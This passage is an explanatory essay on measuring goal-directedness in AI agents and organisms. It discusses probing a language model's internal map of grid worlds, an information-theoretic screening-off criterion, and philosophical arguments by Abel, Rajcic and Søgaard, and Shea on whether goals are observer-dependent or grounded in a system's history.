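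The model chose a best move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Its success depended even more on the walls, falling from 100% on open floors to 67% in mazes. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. When one of two equally short paths contained a useless key, the model collected it in 67% of runs, and reached the goal slightly less often than when there was no key (71% against 76%). The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that its instructions don't always override this association.

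Next they trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. A small neural network identified about 70% of the squares correctly, while a linear probe identified only 39% in a comparable test. The reconstruction often marked several squares near the goal as the goal, but its best guess was on average less than two steps from the right place. After the model had written out its reasoning, accuracy in recovering the map fell from 75% to 60%, while accuracy in predicting the next move rose from 42% to 66%. Random guessing would predict the next move correctly 25% of the time.

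Arghal and colleagues used these maps to test whether the model's mistakes were consistent with its apparent picture of the grid. About 58% of its wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed map. They take this as a sign that many failures come from an inaccurate picture rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Some of the agreement could be chance, since two of the four moves are often equally good. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one, which the researchers attribute partly to forcing a blurred map to give a single goal location.

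Being able to read the goal square from a network doesn't show that the network uses it as a goal. The probes also found walls, and they could presumably find the goal square in a model that avoided it. To test for use, the authors replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, and only at the part of the text that contained the map or just before the answer. Replacing everything the network has computed about the map is much like showing it another map. So the experiment doesn't isolate a goal variable, and the authors say establishing causal links is still an open problem.

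### A direct test of the criterion

An agent that takes its goal as an input, like the one Richens and colleagues trained, would be convenient for testing the screening-off criterion directly. You would choose its goal G at random, always start it from the same state, and record its actions A and some future state S. I(G;S) measures how much the goal affects the outcome. To estimate I(A;G|S), you could train one model to predict the actions from S alone and another to predict them from both S and G, then measure by how many bits knowing G improves the predictions on new runs.

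Several of the goals would have to lead to the same outcome, as the delivery robot's errands do. For example, you could send a language model in a grid to the same square to deliver a letter, meet a friend or collect a key. I(A;G|S) would be positive if the errand affected the route, and the model's attraction to useless keys suggests that the errand might affect it.

Simply counting routes would be misleading. Ten moves with four options each make about a million possible routes, so an agent that wandered at random might never repeat a route in a few thousand runs. Each route in the data would then be paired with exactly one goal. For two equally common goals with the same outcome, the calculation would give a full bit even if the agent had ignored its goal. One check is to shuffle the goals among runs that ended in the same state, calculate again, and count only the excess over the shuffled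 figure.

The either-or goals in the world-model theorem are unsuitable for this test because an optimal agent can fail both parts. Suppose that, in the stiff-door example, k is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 5. The best robot presses blue for 0, 1 and 2 and red for 3, 4 and 5, so I(A;G) is 1 bit. The door opens just as often whichever button the robot presses. If S is the number of times the door opens, I(G;S) is therefore 0 and I(A;G|S) is 1 bit.

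None of the experiments described here measured I(A;G|S) with S as a future state. A test that used an agent's input as G would show only how the agent responds to instructions, which may differ from any goal of its own. The Craftax agent could be used to test something internal. G would be the choice of which weights to copy in, and S would be what the agent has gathered, made and killed by the end of the game. The existing results show that this choice affects the outcome, but not whether the weights for making torches also change how the agent walks or fights in ways that aren't reflected in S.

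## Is having a goal a fact about the system?

If this test showed that the choice of weights affected the Craftax agent's actions only through what it had gathered, made and killed, the agent would meet the criterion for that G and that S. But the experimenter picked both G and S, so a sceptic could say the result reflects the experimenter's way of looking at the agent rather than a goal the agent has.

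*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) defends a general version of this view. Abel and colleagues argue that you can't say whether a system is an agent until you have made several choices that the system itself doesn't determine, and they call a set of such choices a reference frame. They start from a standard definition on which an agent has four features, and argue that judging whether a system has any one of them requires such a choice.

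- An agent is separate from its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which you could count as part of the person or as part of the world.
- An agent is the source of its own actions. A bird flaps its wings, but a wall that collapses when a wrecking ball hits it isn't the source of its collapse. Kenton and colleagues draw this kind of distinction with causal graphs, and their results depend on which variables the graph includes.
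- An agent has a goal.
- An agent adapts its outputs to its inputs. A fixed rule that gives different actions in different situations is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change of the rule counts.

You can describe any system with outputs as if it had a goal. You could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Observing the system can't rule out every such description, because a reward function that gives zero for everything fits all behaviour equally well. To separate meaningful goals from silly ones, you need an additional principle, such as preferring simple goals or asking, as Dennett does, whether the description is useful. Abel and colleagues conclude that whether a system meaningfully has a goal depends, in nearly all cases, on "a reference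 point whose choice is arbitrary".

Abel and colleagues offer this as a philosophical argument, not a formal proof. Most of it seems right, but "arbitrary" is stronger than the argument supports. It shows that you need some principle for choosing a frame, but some principles may still be better than others. They say it is unclear which ways of choosing are defensible, and suggest predictive or explanatory power as a possible standard. Principles with different starting points also sometimes agree, as they do on the broken thermostat. It fails the screening-off criterion because turning its dial changes nothing, fails the causal test because it wouldn't adapt to a different heater, and scores low on Kosoy's measure because a very short program could do what it does.

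### Cheese, or this piece of cheese

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, by the philosophers Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard, raises a more specific problem. Even if we agree that a mouse has a goal, we still have to say what it is. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or secure it for later. If statements p₁, …, pₙ describe one goal, adding pₙ₊₁ describes a more specific one, and it is hard to tell which of the two a system has. For example, a tennis player could be trying to win, or to win by a certain margin.

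The screening-off criterion has the same problem. Take the delivery robot with a single switch for its destination, which picks the muddy path or the clean road at random. It meets the criterion if S is the building it reaches, and also if S is the building together with the state of its wheels. You could deal with this case by leaving out any detail that reveals nothing more about the goal. If D is the detail, then

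I(G;S,D) = I(G;S) + I(G;D|S),

and you drop D when the last term is zero. For this robot the term is zero, so its goal concerns only the building. For the robot with a second switch for the kind of route, the term is 1 bit, so the mud stays in.

This rule doesn't help with details that always go together. If the library contains the town's only café, a robot that reaches the library also reaches the café. But you can separate the two by moving the café to the station on a random half of days. A robot whose switch selects a building then ends up at the café half the time under either setting, so I(G;S) is zero when S is whether it reached the café. For a robot whose switch selects "café" or "the other building", I(G;S) is still 1 bit.

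Many of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions about the mouse can be answered the same way. For example, they ask whether it would run after a new piece of cheese that replaced the old one, and you could find out by replacing the cheese. Some details will always remain untested, and the mouse may have no settled preference about some of them. This makes its goal vague at the edges, but something with vague edges, such as a cloud, can still exist independently of any observer.

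### What the measures measure

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that existing measures don't detect goals. They first criticise the maximum-entropy score of MacDermott and colleagues, which is zero for any mouse in a maze with no cheese, just as it is when the cheese is behind glass. They point out that zero is also the highest possible score in the maze with no cheese, so every behaviour there gets the highest score.

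A tie at zero makes sense as a summary of the evidence, since you can't learn whether a mouse likes cheese by watching it in an empty maze. But a mouse that wants cheese presumably still wants it after someone takes it away. So the score is at most evidence of a goal, not the goal itself.

In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. If the model records only that the mouse ended up in the black hole, its choices make no difference. If the model also records which way it went in, you can define a utility function under which its choices matter. As with the criterion, the result depends on what the modeller counts as an outcome.

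In a third example, two mice smell the same cheese and watch each other. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or just bad at following a scent, which depends on what the first mouse believes about the second, and so on. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to calculate a value, but a quantity can be a fact about the system even if it is impossible to calculate in practice. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that failing to measure something doesn't show that it is absent.

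Looking inside a system may not reveal its goal. Two systems can pursue the same goal with completely different mechanisms, so a probe that detects the goal in one may miss it in the other. A goal may also depend on things outside the system, as in Rajcic and Søgaard's example of a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow.

Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained further classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded. This is weak evidence, because two networks can do the same thing with their internal units in a different order, so their weights are hard to compare one by one. Sorting data points into two classes is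 also not a clear case of having a goal. In the Craftax experiment, separate training runs for the same reward did change many of the same weights, although all the runs started from the same agent.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They write that "if we probe for intentional behavior, we will of course find instances of it." They would still allow such measures, but they ask researchers to state the assumptions behind them and recommend watching how systems behave in realistic simulations instead.

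The quoted remark goes too far, because how well a model fits a system depends on the system as well as the model. The measures often detect no goal. MacDermott and colleagues' score was almost zero for the player that moved mostly at random, and Orseau and colleagues' formula classified the triangle that turned at walls as a device.

### Does choosing the variables make the result arbitrary?

Once you have fixed G, A, S, the range of circumstances and the way of setting G, whether a system meets the screening-off criterion doesn't depend on the observer's preferences. For example, I(G;S) is zero for the robot with a disconnected switch, even if the observer wants the robot to have a goal.

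The result still depends on which variables are chosen, but such choices are common in science. The unemployment rate depends on who counts as looking for work, but once that is defined, the rate is a matter of fact. Speed is a closer comparison, since Abel and colleagues borrow the term "reference frame" from physics. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train travelling at 100 km/h moves at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the track. Both figures are correct, and you can convert one into the other. Similarly, the robot with two switches fails the criterion for its destination but passes it for its destination plus the mud on its wheels, and both results follow from the same set of probabilities.

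The comparison shows that relative facts can be objective, but it only partly supports the defender of goals, because goals differ from speed in two ways. People ask what a system is really trying to do, whereas nobody asks which of the two speeds is really the passenger's own. Also, some choices of S let almost any system satisfy the definition, while no choice of frame in physics makes every statement about speed true. A defender therefore needs rules about which variables are acceptable.

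Kenton and colleagues suggest four for causal models in general, and we can try them on the cases that caused trouble for the criterion.

| Rule | What it does to the choice of S |
|---|---|
| A variable should represent something we are concerned with | Depends openly on the observer's interests |
| It should be clear how to measure the variable and how to set it | Excludes a complete microscopic description of the world next year |
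| Its values should cover every possibility without overlapping | Allows both exact temperatures and "above 20 degrees or not" |
| No value of one variable should logically rule out a value of another | Excludes any S that contains the action itself, such as a full history |

The last rule excludes the most choices of S. It excludes any S that includes which leg the twitching creature moved, because "A is left" and "S is right" would then contradict each other. It doesn't exclude the film of the creature, because a camera can malfunction and record the wrong leg. The film also satisfies the second rule, since you can measure a film and replace it with another. Only the first rule could exclude the film, and most of us would exclude it because we don't care about it.

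An observer's interests can determine which question is asked without determining its answer. But under the rules, the answer to "Does the creature pursue a film of itself?" is still yes, which seems wrong whether or not anyone is interested in the question. The rules also don't determine what a position of the switch represents. If there is a fact about what the creature pursues or what the position represents, it must depend on something not included in G, A and S.

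### History as a source of goals

One candidate is how the system came to behave as it does. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, develops this idea as part of a theory of how states of a brain or machine can be about things in the world. Shea, a philosopher of mind, says that producing an outcome is a "task function" of a system if two conditions hold:

- The system produces the outcome in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions.
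- Natural selection, learning from feedback or the survival of an organism has stabilised the production of that outcome, or someone designed the system to produce it.

A ball that constantly shakes itself will reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, but it fails the first condition because it does the same thing whatever its circumstances. The second condition narrows Wright's formula, which Shea thinks covers too much. For example, a hose may keep leaking gas because the gas poisons everyone who comes to repair it. The hose then leaks because of what leaking does, which fits Wright's formula, but this process isn't on Shea's list.

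Shea uses the example of a machine that moves along a line to explain how history matters. One register, t, holds a fixed target value, and another, r, tracks the machine's position. The machine drives its wheels according to the difference t − r and stops when the difference is zero, at a point T. If you push it away from T, it comes back. There is a power source at T, and the machine would eventually stop working if it didn't recharge there.

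Suppose an earthquake in an engineer's workshop happens to throw together an identical machine. A random event then changes its register t, and it starts going to another place, T′. Shea argues that nothing so far settles whether the machine has failed to reach its target or succeeded in reaching a new one. But if it had been recharging at T for a while, those visits would be part of the reason that it was still running and still disposed to go there, so going to T′ would be a mistake.

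The screening-off criterion can't detect this difference. If you treat t as G and set it randomly to one of two values, the machine goes to the corresponding place and passes the test whether or not it has a history. A history can also give a reason to interpret a variable's values one way rather than another, which mutual information can't do. For example, the designers of the thermostat that was wired backwards meant the position marked 18 to produce 18 degrees.

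History also bears on Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of the two minus signs. On Shea's account, if a behaviour helped an animal's ancestors survive by keeping them warm, then the behaviour is for keeping warm, even if a perverse wish for cold would fit it equally well. Linking goals to survival is one of the additional assumptions Armstrong and Mindermann said we would need, but it is a general assumption about where goals come from and doesn't require guessing what this animal is likely to want.

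A history can also help choose S. When a macaque reaches for a grape, moving its arm and getting the grape both help explain why it reaches again, but Shea counts only getting the grape as contributing directly. A history would also exclude the film of the twitching creature, assuming that no such film has ever helped the creature survive or taught it to twitch.

If t has always held the same value, the machine's history shows that reaching T is a success, but not what any other value of t would stand for. Determining that would require a more varied history, for instance one in which the machine had found power in several places and stored each location in t. All its successes would then fit the rule that t stands for the location of the power, and this rule would also cover values t had never held.

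Different kinds of history can also conflict. A rat can learn to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its brain. Learning has stabilised this behaviour, so it has a task function, but it does nothing for the rat's survival and is a disadvantage in evolutionary terms. Shea accepts that such conflicts occur and regards them as marginal.

Abel and colleagues could object that treating history as the source of goals is just another choice of frame. In a reply to critics, Shea agrees that the theorist has to work out which behaviours count as successes. The argument that this choice isn't arbitrary is that, in nature, the outcomes systems produce robustly also tend to be ones that selection, learning or survival has stabilised, so knowing that an outcome belongs to this group lets you infer a good deal more about the system. By contrast, you can infer almost nothing else about something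 from knowing that it is a physical object under 10 kg. This is a better defence than pointing out that every science chooses its variables, because it gives a reason for preferring some choices to others.

Under this theory, whether a system has a goal doesn't depend on any observer, but it does depend on the system's past as well as its present state. Two identical machines can therefore differ in whether they have a goal, which is awkward, and the difference doesn't help you predict what either machine will do next. Koons took the opposite view of a similar case, holding that a bird formed by chance in a swamp would have wings for flying from the start. Shea considers defining functions by future benefits instead, but rejects this because almost any effect would be beneficial in some circumstances, and because a benefit that hasn't happened yet can't explain why the system acts now.

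Another proposal is that goals come from how an organism keeps itself going. *A Matter of Time* (Amahury J., 2026) defines goal-directedness as "viability-biased maintenance", starting from the fact that the structures an organism depends on decay and have to be regenerated. This ties goals to something the organism is doing now, but it seems to leave out goals that don't serve survival, such as the target-seeking torpedo's. Shea includes these by allowing design as a source of goals, and gives the example of a robot built to find a power source and use the energy to blow itself up.

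### Purposes of one's own

The robot's purpose comes from whoever built it. Shea argues that this is the critical difference between today's AI agents and living things (*AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, 2026). Both have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, but an AI agent's are imposed from outside, whereas an organism has its own. Shea holds that an AI system's purposes are still imposed from outside when it starts to pursue goals that its designers didn't want. On this view, a system doesn't have to be made of biological material to have purposes of its own. Shea sees "tiny hints" that AI systems could acquire such purposes, and thinks people could choose to develop them as increasingly powerful tools instead.

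If this is right, learning from feedback can't be enough to give a system a purpose of its own. Such learning is one source of task functions in Shea's 2018 definition, and programs trained by reinforcement learning also learn from feedback. Engineers choose what to reward these programs for, but a dog that has learned to fetch still has purposes of its own, even though its trainer chose what to reward. The difference between a trained program and a bacterium, whose sources of nourishment nobody chose, therefore probably depends on more than one piece of learned behaviour.

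The screening-off criterion doesn't determine whose purpose a goal is. A switch that an engineer sets and a state that evolution produced could both meet it by affecting a system's actions only through future states. Kenton and colleagues come closer to addressing this when they discuss a thermostat's designers, but they consider what the designers would have done if the world had been different, whereas Shea's account of functions depends on what past behaviour actually led to.

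Some of the disagreement about whether goals are real may come from using one word for two properties. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea uses "outcome-directedness" for a pattern in what a system does, and "goal-directedness" for behaviour that comes from real internal representations. The planner and the lookup table from the discussion of Dennett are equally outcome-directed, but only the planner has a register that could represent a destination.

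The two properties also differ in how consistent a system has to be. Attributing goals on the basis of a pattern in behaviour requires the behaviour to be somewhat consistent, but a system with real internal representations of its goals need not behave consistently. Shea gives the example of someone at a buffet who wants both to eat and to keep the respect of friends, and who will achieve neither aim if the balance between them keeps changing. Similarly, a robot could have one register that sends it to the library with a book every morning and another that sends it to fetch the book back every afternoon. Each register could pass the screening-off criterion, which tests one G at a time, but an observer who saw only where the book was each night would have no reason to think that the robot was trying to do anything with it. Shea therefore argues that an account of agency based on internal representations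 should also require mechanisms that keep a system's goals from undermining each other.
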